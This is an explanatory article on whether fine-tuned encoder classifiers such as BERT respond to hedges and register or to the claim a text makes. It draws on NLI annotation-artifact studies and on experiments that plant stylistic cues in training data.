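# Whether BERT-style encoder classifiers respond to phrasing or to the claim a text makes

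## Encoder classifiers, hedges and the claim a text makes

An encoder model is a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and turns it into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The best known is BERT, which Google published in 2018. Researchers and companies fine-tune these models, which means training them further on labelled examples. This produces a classifier, a program that takes a text and returns a label such as "favour", "negative" or "uncertain". Political scientists use these labels to measure what people think of candidates and policies, and they usually treat each label as a judgement of what the text says.

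A classifier's label can also depend on how a text phrases its claim. Someone who believes that a tax works can say so flatly or cautiously, in official prose or in slang, and a classifier trained on examples may have learned to rely on any of these differences.

### From text to label

Encoder classifiers still follow BERT's design. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token is represented by a vector that passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT (110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers) and 24 in the larger (340 million). In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, both before and after it. Text generators such as GPT use a different design, the decoder, in which a token draws only on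 what came before it. If "It seems the tax may work" ended in "fail" instead, the vector for "seems" would change in an encoder but not in a decoder.

Pretraining comes first and needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the model to predict them. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a blank, but because blanks never occur in real use, they replaced a tenth with random words and left another tenth unchanged. Filling the gap in "the tax ___ raise enough money" requires some information about the topic and about whether "will", "may" or "won't" fits the surrounding sentences. This is good reason to expect a pretrained encoder to carry information about both claims and phrasing.

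Fine-tuning determines how the classifier uses that information. BERT puts a special token in front of every text, and that token's final vector, *C*, represents the whole text. For a task with *K* labels, Devlin and colleagues add one layer of weights, *W*, and compute the label probabilities as softmax(*CW*ᵀ). The layer gives each label a raw score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *C* has 768 entries in the smaller BERT, so a classifier with the labels "favour", "against" and "neither" needs only 2,304 new weights. Training adjusts these weights and all of BERT's existing parameters to raise the probability of the correct label on each example. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's 2018 processors.

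Devlin and colleagues note that *C* does not meaningfully represent a sentence until fine-tuning, when the labels are the only training signal. If hedged sentences in the training data are labelled "against" more often than unhedged ones, leaning towards "against" whenever a sentence contains "may" will improve the classifier's training score, whether or not it can identify the claim.

### Encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

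The original BERT is still widely used. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, count 90 million downloads of its smaller version in March 2025. Its main successor is ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained on 2 trillion tokens in sizes of 149 and 395 million parameters. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with BERT's 512. Builders of single-language encoders now mostly start from this design, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish encoder. A multilingual relative, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 languages. Weller and colleagues rebuilt ModernBERT with public training data as a family of models named Ettin, which range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. On GLUE, a standard set of English sentence-classification tests, they report an average of 84.7 for the smaller BERT, 88.4 for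 the smaller ModernBERT and 88.9 for the Ettin encoder of about the same size.

DeBERTaV3 is an older model but still hard to beat. It belongs to a second family of encoders, which are pretrained to spot replaced words instead of filling blanks. A small helper model swaps some tokens for plausible alternatives, and the encoder classifies every token as original or replaced. As Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ModernELECTRA*, the alternatives are often near-synonyms, so the encoder is trained extensively to tell similar wordings apart. They credit this for the family's strength in classification. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, trained both designs on the same French data and found that DeBERTaV3 did better on benchmarks overall, while ModernBERT's main advantage was speed. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026)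 reports a similar result for Latvian.

New encoders continued to appear in 2026. Shtopko and colleagues trained one with 31 million parameters that scores 86.0 on GLUE, higher than BERT, at little more than a quarter of BERT's size. Liquid AI made two by converting small text generators (decoders). Hugging Face's *LFM2.5-Encoders for Fast Long-Context Inference on CPU* (2026) reports Liquid AI's own tests, in which the larger encoder ranked fourth of 14 models. This result is in slight tension with Weller and colleagues' finding that converted decoders generally perform worse than models trained as encoders from the start. However, Liquid AI's comparison did not hold the training data fixed, so it cannot overturn that finding.

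Only a new test can show whether a 2019 finding about BERT holds for ModernBERT. But the training method has hardly changed. People still fine-tune these models on labelled examples with a small classification layer on top, so relying on a hedge such as "may" can still reduce training error when the word correlates with the label.

### Why not use a large language model?

Cost is the main reason to use an encoder classifier instead of a prompted language model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with two prompted language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On IMDB film reviews, the best encoder (RoBERTa, a retrained BERT) scored 94.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100. Claude scored 96.48 when its prompt included worked examples. Classifying a million reviews cost about $33 with the encoder and $2,120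 with Claude. On shorter snippets of film reviews, BERT scored 94.42 and Claude 94.41, and the price ratio was even larger. Stronger language models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy figures are somewhat dated.

Encoders also do well for their size. Weller and colleagues trained encoders and decoders on identical data. Their plain-language account, Hugging Face's *Ettin Suite* (2025), gives the scores on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. An encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. These decoders are much smaller than commercial chatbots, so the result is relevant to choosing a model to run on one's own machine but is little evidence about the largest models. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, still recommends encoders wherever the input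 is bounded and the output is a label.

Fine-tuned encoders also suit research because a researcher can archive the model file, rerun it years later and keep sensitive texts in-house, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice. Partly for these reasons, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Political DEBATE*, offer DeBERTa-based classifiers for political text as an open and far cheaper alternative. Valdes Gonzalez adds that an encoder gives a probability for every label, while many hosted models return only the label or a rough stand-in for confidence. These probabilities help researchers study phrasing, because a hedge can change a probability considerably without changing the label.

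### Hedges and other features of phrasing

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, trace the idea to the linguist George Lakoff and give the example of a doctor who tells a patient "I think you need surgery immediately!" Their examples of hedges include modal verbs ("could", "might"), phrases such as "I think", and weasel words such as "some believe". They warn that these words do not always signal uncertainty. In "You could park here for free in 1990", "could" expresses no doubt. A booster, such as "definitely", strengthens commitment. The distinction is not sharp, and Katerenchuk and Levitan list "clearly" with the weasel words even though it is a booster in most sentences.

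Register is how formal or casual a text's language is. "The levy has attained its objectives" and "yeah the tax totally works" differ in register, though the second also contains a booster, "totally". Tone is the attitude that the wording conveys, such as warmth, anger or sarcasm. Propositional content is the claim a text makes, and it can stay the same while all of these change.

Phrasing is harder to separate from the claim with hedges than with register. "The tax may work" and "The tax works" are strictly different propositions, because the first can be true of a tax that later fails. Treating "may" as phrasing is therefore a choice about what counts as the claim. That choice is sensible for studying which side a writer takes, but not for studying how sure the writer is.

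### Stance and sentiment

Many studies have used sentiment to measure opinion, but the two can easily differ. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as "How an individual would answer a proposition" and sentiment as "Positive or negative emotional valence". His example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", expresses positive sentiment but a negative stance toward Trump. A text can also express a stance without showing any feeling. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" states a stance, but an enthusiast or a resigned progressive could have written it.

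Stance is a position on a target, such as a person, policy or claim. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, write basic sentiment as a function of the text alone, Sentiment(*T*), and stance as a function of the text given a target, Stance(*T*|*G*), with the values "favour", "against" and "none". In 4,063 tweets labelled for both, on topics such as abortion and climate change, they found a Cramér's V of 0.12, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Half of the climate change tweets were negative in sentiment, while 59% agreed that climate change is a real concern, as one would expect from people who are worried about it.

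Burnham treats stance detection as deciding whether a human reader would infer from a text that it expresses support for a position. On that view a hedge seldom matters, because a cautious endorsement is still an endorsement. But he also quotes an older definition by the linguists Biber and Finegan, in which stance covers "attitudes, feelings, judgments, or commitment", and a hedge changes the commitment. Whether a stance classifier should ignore hedges therefore depends on which definition its users have in mind. The usual labels, "favour", "against" and "neither", fit the narrower first definition because they record only the direction of a stance.

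### Four sentences about a tax

Four short sentences are enough to pull phrasing and claim apart.

| | The claim is that it works | The claim is that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | The tax works | The tax fails |
| **Hedged** | It seems the tax may work | It seems the tax may fail |

Moving down a column changes only the hedging, and moving along a row changes only the claim. Take a stance classifier with the tax as its target, and let *s* be the probability it gives to "favour". The phrasing effect is the average size of the change in *s* when only the hedge changes:

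phrasing effect = ½ ( |*s*(works) − *s*(may work)| + |*s*(fails) − *s*(may fail)| )

The content effect is the average size of the change when only the claim changes:

content effect = ½ ( |*s*(works) − *s*(fails)| + |*s*(may work) − *s*(may fail)| )

Three invented classifiers show how the numbers behave.

| Classifier | works | may work | fails | may fail | Phrasing effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
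| Claim-follower | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Softener | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Hedge-follower | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The hedge-follower treats caution as opposition. With a cut-off of 0.5 for "favour", it gets two of the four sentences wrong. The softener gets all four right, so checking only its labels would reveal no problem. But if a researcher averaged its probabilities into an index of support, or discarded the texts it classified with low confidence, cautious writers would count for less.

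The bars around each difference take its absolute value so that opposite changes don't cancel. Hedging lowers the softener's score for "works" by 0.35 and raises its score for "fails" by 0.35, so a plain average would be zero and hide the effect. The plain average is still useful alongside the average of absolute values because it helps distinguish a push in one direction, as with the hedge-follower (−0.50), from a pull toward the middle, as with the softener (zero).

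Four sentences are too few to rely on alone. The hedged versions are twice as long as the flat ones, so a classifier that responds to length would also show a phrasing effect. A proper test needs many claims and many different hedges. The content effect could also have another explanation. "Fails" is a negative word, so a classifier that merely counts negative words would show a large content effect here. That classifier would misclassify "Every attack on the tax fails", which has the same verb but the opposite stance.

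Reliance on phrasing therefore means a large phrasing effect in a task where phrasing should not affect the output. In some tasks, the phrasing effect should be large. In the Wikipedia data that Katerenchuk and Levitan used, annotators had marked each sentence as certain or uncertain, along with the phrases that made it so. By that standard, both flat sentences about the tax are certain and both hedged ones are uncertain. If *s* is the probability of "uncertain", a perfect classifier would have a phrasing effect of 1 and a content effect of 0.

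Speaker commitment, which is how far an author presents something as true, lies in between. Suppose the task is to rate each writer's commitment to the claim that the tax works. "The tax works" belongs at the top of the scale and "The tax fails" at the bottom, with "may work" somewhat above the middle and "may fail" somewhat below it. These are the softener's scores. They would understate cautious writers' views in an index of support, but they are about right as a measure of commitment.

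Human labels can make it even harder to separate a response to phrasing from a response to the claim. An annotator who has to choose between "favour", "against" and "neither" might label "It seems the tax may work" as "neither" because the writer has not clearly taken a side. A classifier trained on such labels would also show a phrasing effect, learned from the annotators.

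## Cue words in the training labels

A classifier learns to rely on a hedge only if the hedge helps predict the labels in its training data. Researchers can check this by counting words in the data before training a model. They have done most of this counting on natural language inference (NLI) data, where a pair of sentences is labeled entailment if the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it leaves it open. Some stance classifiers, including the political ones from Burnham and colleagues, are NLI models that take the text as the premise and a statement such as "The author supports the tax" as the hypothesis.

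The best-studied NLI dataset is SNLI, which a Stanford group released in 2015 with about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one neutral sentence was "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". Workers who write many such sentences fall back on habits, such as adding a purpose ("to help..."), and these habits tie certain words to certain labels.

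### Pointwise mutual information

The usual measure of such a tie is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

In an invented set of 900 hypotheses, 300 for each label, "might" appears in 60 neutral hypotheses, 15 entailments and 15 contradictions. So *p*(might) is 90/900, or 0.1, and *p*(neutral) is 1/3. If the two were unrelated, 0.1 × 1/3, or one hypothesis in 30, would be neutral and contain "might". The actual share is 60/900, or one in 15, which is twice as high, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. For each of the other labels, the share is half of what chance would give, and the PMI is −1 bit. A classifier that answered "neutral" whenever a hypothesis contained "might" would be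 right for two thirds of those hypotheses.

With three equally common labels, PMI cannot exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a word that occurs only once reaches that ceiling automatically. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, therefore added 100 to every count, which pulls rare words towards zero. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a *z*-statistic instead, which takes account of the number of times a word occurs, *n*:

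*z* = ( *p̂* − *p*₀ ) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *p̂* is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected by chance, 1/3 in SNLI. The invented "might" example has a *z* of 6.7. The cut-off that Gardner and colleagues apply to SNLI is about 5, which is strict because they test 28,000 words at once. A common word with a slight skew can score much higher. One that occurs 10,000 times and has the neutral label 40% of the time has a PMI of only 0.26 bits but a *z* of 14. In SNLI, the top neutral words by *z* are "to" and "for", which fits annotators' habit of adding a purpose.

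### Guessing the label without the premise

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do little better than always picking the most common label, which would score 34.3% on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for always picking the most common label.

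In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a small neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. The gap was widest on SNLI, where the network scored 69.0%. It gained nothing on the other four, none of which had hypotheses that people wrote to fit a label.

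The words behind these scores differ by label. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", because workers replaced specific words like "dog" with general ones like "animal". Neutral hypotheses contain modifiers and superlatives such as "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite", which add a detail that the caption leaves open. In Poliak and colleagues' count, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of those with "sleeping", since sleeping rules out almost any other activity. Length is also a cue, as the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

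These accuracies don't measure reliance on phrasing, because "sleeping" and "animal" are part of what a sentence claims, and "nobody" reverses the claim. Some hypotheses can also be guessed from general knowledge. In one of the ten datasets, the network correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the idea that a campaign was. The effect of form is clearer in another dataset, where software swapped words for supposed paraphrases and often produced broken English. Poliak and colleagues sampled 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled "entailed" and 50 that it had correctly labelled "not entailed". They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others. Bad grammar seems to have become a cue for "not entailed", without any single give-away word.

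Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether models that see both sentences benefit from the cues. They split SNLI's test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which were the rest. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. These models predate BERT, and the hard items may be harder for other reasons, so the gap only suggests that models benefit from the cues. The equivalent test for stance withholds the target instead of the premise.

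### Hedges as cues

None of SNLI's top neutral cues is a hedge. When asked to write something that might be true, SNLI's workers added a detail and stated it without hedging. Language models do not always do the same. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as the workers and had each model write new hypotheses for about a third of the captions. The table lists some of the strongest cues and the share of each word's uses that fall under the label.

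| Label | SNLI, written by people | New version by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Humans" 95%, "least" 92% | "There" 99%, "outdoors" 87% |
| Neutral | "favorite" 88%, "tall" 85% | "may" 98%, "could" 98% |
| Contradiction | "Nobody" 93%, "sleeping" 84% | "not" 94%, "sitting" 83% |

Mistral used "may" 3,815 times and "could" 1,311 times, and 98% of the uses of each word had the neutral label. That gives each a PMI of 1.56 bits with the label, almost the maximum. Logic gives little reason for this link, because a hedge weakens a claim, and a premise that entails a claim also entails a weaker version of it. If two women are hiking in the wilderness, it is true that they are outdoors and also true, if odd to say, that they may be outdoors. The link probably comes from the instruction to write something that might be true, which Mistral seems to have carried over into the sentences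 themselves. Neither word is among the ten most frequent neutral cues for GPT-4 or Llama. Llama used "actually", a word that adds emphasis, 2,075 times, and 94% of those uses were in contradictions.

BERT classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI, 86% on Mistral's version, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. A classifier that learns one writer's cues can do poorly on another writer's sentences. In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), the classifier trained on Mistral's hypotheses scored 86% on Mistral's but only 51% on those written by people.

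The problem persists with much newer language models. *SEA-NLI* (2026) is an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, built from sentences written by GPT-5.2. In a pilot of 2,400 pairs, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues found that "might", "may", "perhaps" and "likely" were spuriously correlated with the neutral label. They banned such words from neutral hypotheses and told GPT-5.2 to describe a specific action or state for which the premise gives no evidence. SNLI's workers had done roughly the same without being told to. They also filtered out any pair that a word-counting classifier or DeBERTaV3 labelled correctly. About 2% of the candidates survived the first round, and GPT-5.2 rewrote the others for up to four rounds in all.

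As a check, Chomphooyod and colleagues withheld the premise from two language models, and their F1 fell from 77–88 to 21–29, below the 33 that the study takes as chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had trained the models on SEA-NLI's labels, so they had no chance to learn its cues. A model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would also score only about 17 on this measure if the labels were balanced. Length remained a usable cue. Guessing "entailment" for the longest hypotheses, "contradiction" for middling ones and "neutral" for the shortest scored 54 on the benchmark's hard set, which Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute to the set's uneven mix of labels.

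### Raters who respond to phrasing

In these NLI datasets, the cues came from the people who wrote the sentences, but labels can also follow phrasing because of the people who judge a text. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, studied hedging, storytelling and emotion in two collections of arguments. One, from IBM, has about 5,300 short arguments, each scored by the share of 15 to 17 crowd workers who said they would recommend it for a debate speech. The other has 11,567 comments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, about half of which earned a "delta", which users award to a comment that has changed their mind.

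Quensel and colleagues counted hedges with a word list and some grammar rules, and used fine-tuned RoBERTa models to detect stories and emotions. Each additional hedge was associated with a score 0.011 lower on IBM's scale from 0 to 1, but with 3% higher odds of a delta on Reddit. Storytelling, tested by itself, was also associated with lower IBM scores and higher odds of a delta. A classifier that accurately reproduced its training labels could therefore learn a small penalty for hedging from IBM's ratings, or a small bonus from Reddit's deltas. Better-written examples would not remove this kind of cue, because similar raters would show the same preference when labelling them.

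The effects are tiny, however. Hedging alone accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in IBM's scores, and the best model with all the features accounts for about 4%. The Reddit bonus may partly be an effect of length, since longer comments have room for more hedges. The word list is also broad enough to count the "can" in an argument that gambling "can be addictive", and that argument received a perfect score. The storytelling result is less stable than the hedging one, because storytelling's effect on IBM's scores turned positive once the analysis allowed features to interact. The study is also correlational, so people may hedge more when their argument is weak, and raters may be reacting to the weakness.

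### Which correlations are spurious?

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which, for every word, *p*(label | word) is the same for all labels. Even "amazing" in a film review should carry no information about the label on its own, because a review can negate it or use it sarcastically. They accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use the word, but they are concerned with tests of understanding, which a system should not be able to pass by spotting it.

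They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose reviews containing "amazing" are evenly split between positive and negative, but the dataset's builders reject a fraction *r* of the negative ones. The share of the remaining reviews that are positive is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is a half when *r* is 0 and two-thirds when *r* is 0.5. As a dataset collected this way grows, its share of positive reviews approaches the same value, so the skew becomes easier to detect but no smaller.

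Gardner and colleagues then tested whether a model learns such skews. They gave single words, without any context, to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in context. Experiments that plant a cue in otherwise normal training sentences avoid this problem.

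Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this view treats two kinds of correlation as one. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Eisenstein therefore considers the correlation with "pizza" the worrying one. It is also more likely to fail in other data, since tastes in food vary more than the meaning of "amazing".

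A word can also be relevant to the label without correlating with it. Consider a dataset made up equally of "was great", "wasn't great", "was awful" and "wasn't awful". Every word appears equally often in positive and negative examples, so each has a PMI of zero with the label, yet changing either word in an example flips its label. Real text is almost never this balanced, so Gardner and colleagues' definition would flag nearly every dataset. Eisenstein's alternative requires someone who knows the task well enough to say which changes shouldn't affect the label.

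For hedges, that drawback is worth accepting, because whether a link is spurious depends on the task. A link between "may" and "against" is spurious in a stance dataset, while a link between "may" and "uncertain" is part of the task in a dataset about commitment. Under Gardner and colleagues' rule, both would count as spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features fall between "pizza" and "amazing", in that the label depends on them but they can't determine it alone. "Not" is an obvious candidate, because a model shouldn't treat it as proof of contradiction but still needs to take it into account.

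According to the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), one practical sign of a spurious link is that it disappears when the text comes from a different source. For example, negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text that people produced under more natural conditions.

### Product-of-experts training

Deleting the examples that contain a cue can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a cue for those labels instead. Product-of-experts training keeps the data and adds a second model that receives only the hypothesis. In the standard version, training multiplies the two models' label probabilities, so the main model learns little from examples that the second one already classifies correctly.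 The second model is dropped after training.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried a simpler relative of this method on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, an encoder of 14 million parameters. Each training example gets a weight of roughly 1/*c*^1.5, where *c* is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its preferred label. An example such as "Nobody is sleeping", with a confidence of 0.91, should then count for about a quarter as much as one with a confidence of 0.38. (The weights that Mathew reports differ by a factor of ten, which the formula doesn't produce.)

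Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, or about 20 of the 9,824 test items. Agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 items that combined negation with heavy overlap between premise and hypothesis, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or about six items. SNLI's test sentences contain the same cues as its training sentences, so a model that relies less on them should lose a little accuracy on the test set. Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether the method worked.

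The drop in agreement is more informative, but it needs a reference point. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right. Mathew gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%. Only the second is compatible with the other results, because a classifier with 89.1% accuracy would have to agree with a 57.7% model on at least 46.8% of items, and the reported agreement is 45.00%. That is close to the 45.8% expected of a perfect classifier. But a hypothesis-only model with 45.8% accuracy detects cues poorly, given that Proebsting and Poliak's BERT version reached 72% on SNLI. Reweighting can only reduce the influence of cues that the hypothesis-only model has learned, and this one had missed many of them.

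## Experiments that plant a stylistic cue in the training data

Word counts can show which words correlate with the labels in a dataset, but not which of these cues a classifier uses. An experimenter can test this by planting a cue, rewording labelled texts so that a stylistic feature correlates with the label, and fine-tuning a classifier on them. The experimenter then tests the classifier on two sets of new texts, one in which the correlation still holds and one in which it is reversed. If the classifier ignores the feature, it should do about equally well on both.

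In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted seven such cues. They used Yelp reviews rated one to five stars, beer reviews, and Reddit comments from the Go Emotions collection. The comments had four labels, which the researchers ordered by intensity as neutral, amusement, joy and excitement.

### Seven planted cues

The simplest cue is the word "honestly", which has no bearing on whether a meal was good. Zhou and colleagues removed every occurrence, then inserted the word at the start of a random sentence in 25% of the two-star reviews, 50% of the three-star reviews, 75% of the four-star reviews and all of the five-star reviews. They added it to none of the one-star reviews. In the reversed test set, which they call the anti-test set, every one-star review has the word and no five-star review does. For the emotion labels, the share rises in steps of one third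 from neutral to excitement.

For the register cue, Meta's language model Llama2-70b rewrote the texts using one of two prompts, one for complex sentences and professional language and the other for short sentences and casual, spoken words. Both prompts included an instruction to keep the original meaning. The share of formal reviews rises with the star rating exactly as it does for "honestly", and the rest are casual, so all five-star training reviews are formal and all one-star training reviews are casual.

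Three more cues follow the same pattern. One uses 15 phrases such as "frankly speaking" in place of the single word. Another adds a sentence saying where the author wrote the review, naming a country in highly rated reviews and a city in others. The third is an imitation of Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, first with the link between cue and rating intact and then with it reversed.

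| Planted cue | Higher labels | Lower labels | Yelp | Go Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | "honestly" | no "honestly" | 63.4 → 36.4 | 91.4 → 20.3 |
| Synonyms | one of 15 phrases | none of them | 63.5 → 44.8 | 91.0 → 50.2 |
| Place | country | city | 65.0 → 38.1 | 91.5 → 33.7 |
| Register | formal | casual | 60.8 → 41.5 | 89.1 → 30.2 |
| Author | Shakespeare | Hemingway | 60.4 → 33.3 | 73.7 → 18.7 |

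The last two cues concern topic rather than phrasing. BERT had to rate a beer's palate from a text that also discussed its aroma or appearance. When aroma reviews accompanied high palate ratings in the training data and appearance reviews accompanied low ones, reversing this pattern in the test data cut accuracy from 78.8% to 66.4%. When the aroma review always had the same rating as the palate review in training, breaking that match in the test data cut accuracy from 91.2% to 69.5%.

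BERT clearly used every cue. None of the countries and cities in the test texts had appeared in training, so to use the place cue, BERT must have learned something about the two kinds of place. This shows that a cue need not be a particular word. BERT also picked up register, an even looser category that is spread over vocabulary and sentence structure.

But BERT also used the content of the reviews. Yelp's five ratings are equally common here, so a classifier that answered "five stars" for every formal review and "one star" for every casual one would score 40% on the normal test and 0% on the reversed one. BERT scored 60.8% and 41.5%. Combining register with content was reasonable given the training data, from which a person might also conclude that a formal review never has one star. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that register overrode some of the content in BERT's predictions, but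 not that BERT failed to understand the reviews.

### Did the rewriting change the ratings?

The register result depends on the rewrites keeping each review's opinion intact. If formal language made a furious one-star review sound merely disappointed, BERT could misclassify it because its content had changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that middling reviews may have shifted in this way. They had GPT-4 rate the rewrites on a scale from 1 to 5, and the formal Yelp reviews averaged 4.10 for keeping the original attitude. They describe their scores as very high, but a 4 on this scale means only "75% similar". They report no ratings for the casual versions. The author rewrites are riskier because those prompts did not ask Llama to preserve the meaning.

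Their data provide a partial check on whether the rewrites themselves caused most of the drop in BERT's accuracy when the link between formality and star rating is reversed. A parameter λ (lambda) sets the strength of the cue in training by multiplying all the probabilities. At λ = 0.8, for example, 80% of five-star reviews are formal instead of 100%, and 60% of four-star reviews instead of 75%. The test texts stay the same at every λ, so if the rewrites had caused most of the drop, it would have remained large when λ fell. The table shows the drop in percentage points.

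| Cue and dataset | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", Yelp | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Register, Yelp | 19 | 10 | 4 |
| "Honestly", Go Emotions | 71 | 31 | 6 |
| Register, Go Emotions | 59 | 23 | 13 |

On Yelp, the drop for register shrinks from 19 points to 4, so altered opinions can explain only about 4 of the 19. On Go Emotions, they could explain up to 13 of the 59 points. Most of the effect must come from the link BERT learned in training.

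The table also shows how quickly a few exceptions weaken a cue. At λ = 1, every five-star training review contains "honestly". At λ = 0.8, a fifth of them lack it, and the drop on Yelp is two thirds smaller. The effect of register weakens more slowly. At λ = 1 it is smaller than the effect of "honestly", but at λ = 0.6 it is larger on both datasets. One-star reviews are never formal at any λ, so even the weakest version of the register cue has no exceptions among them.

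### Larger models and robust training

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models, decoders with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and tried three training methods designed to resist misleading cues. Two of them, A2R and CR (causal rationalization), select the part of a text that justifies the label and predict from that part. A2R selects whole sentences.

The third, AFR, comes from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. It fine-tunes a classifier normally on 80% of the training data, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the other 20%. In this second stage, each example's weight depends on *p*, the probability that the first-stage classifier gave to the correct label:

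weight ∝ exp(−*γp*)

Another factor balances the labels. The constant *γ* controls how much weight the classifier's mistakes get. With *γ* = 4, an example with *p* = 0.20 counts about 20 times as much as one with *p* = 0.95. A classifier that relies on a cue should do badly on examples that contradict it, so those examples gain weight without anyone having to identify the cue.

The next table compares accuracy with the link intact and reversed, at λ = 1.

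| Model | "Honestly", Yelp | "Honestly", Go Emotions | Register, Yelp | Register, Go Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.4 → 36.4 | 91.4 → 20.3 | 60.8 → 41.5 | 89.1 → 30.2 |
| Llama3-8b | 72.6 → 67.0 | 83.9 → 49.3 | 69.5 → 61.0 | 88.4 → 45.2 |
| A2R | 53.3 → 43.6 | 69.0 → 50.2 | 51.0 → 21.2 | 67.5 → 25.9 |
| CR | 55.5 → 44.8 | 69.3 → 41.6 | 53.6 → 47.8 | 74.5 → 64.1 |
| AFR | 64.1 → 36.9 | 90.2 → 20.8 | 60.3 → 42.0 | 88.6 → 28.6 |

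Llama3-8b held up well on Yelp but lost more than 40 points on Go Emotions when register was reversed. With the author cue, it did no better than BERT on Go Emotions, falling from 74.8% to 17.6%. More parameters didn't reliably help. On Yelp with the author cue, the 13-billion-parameter Llama2 lost 11 points and the 7-billion one lost 6. The larger model also fell from 72.7% to 16.9% on Yelp with "honestly", but that result may rest on a single run, because its variance is given as the error message "#DIV/0!". These models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence about current language models.

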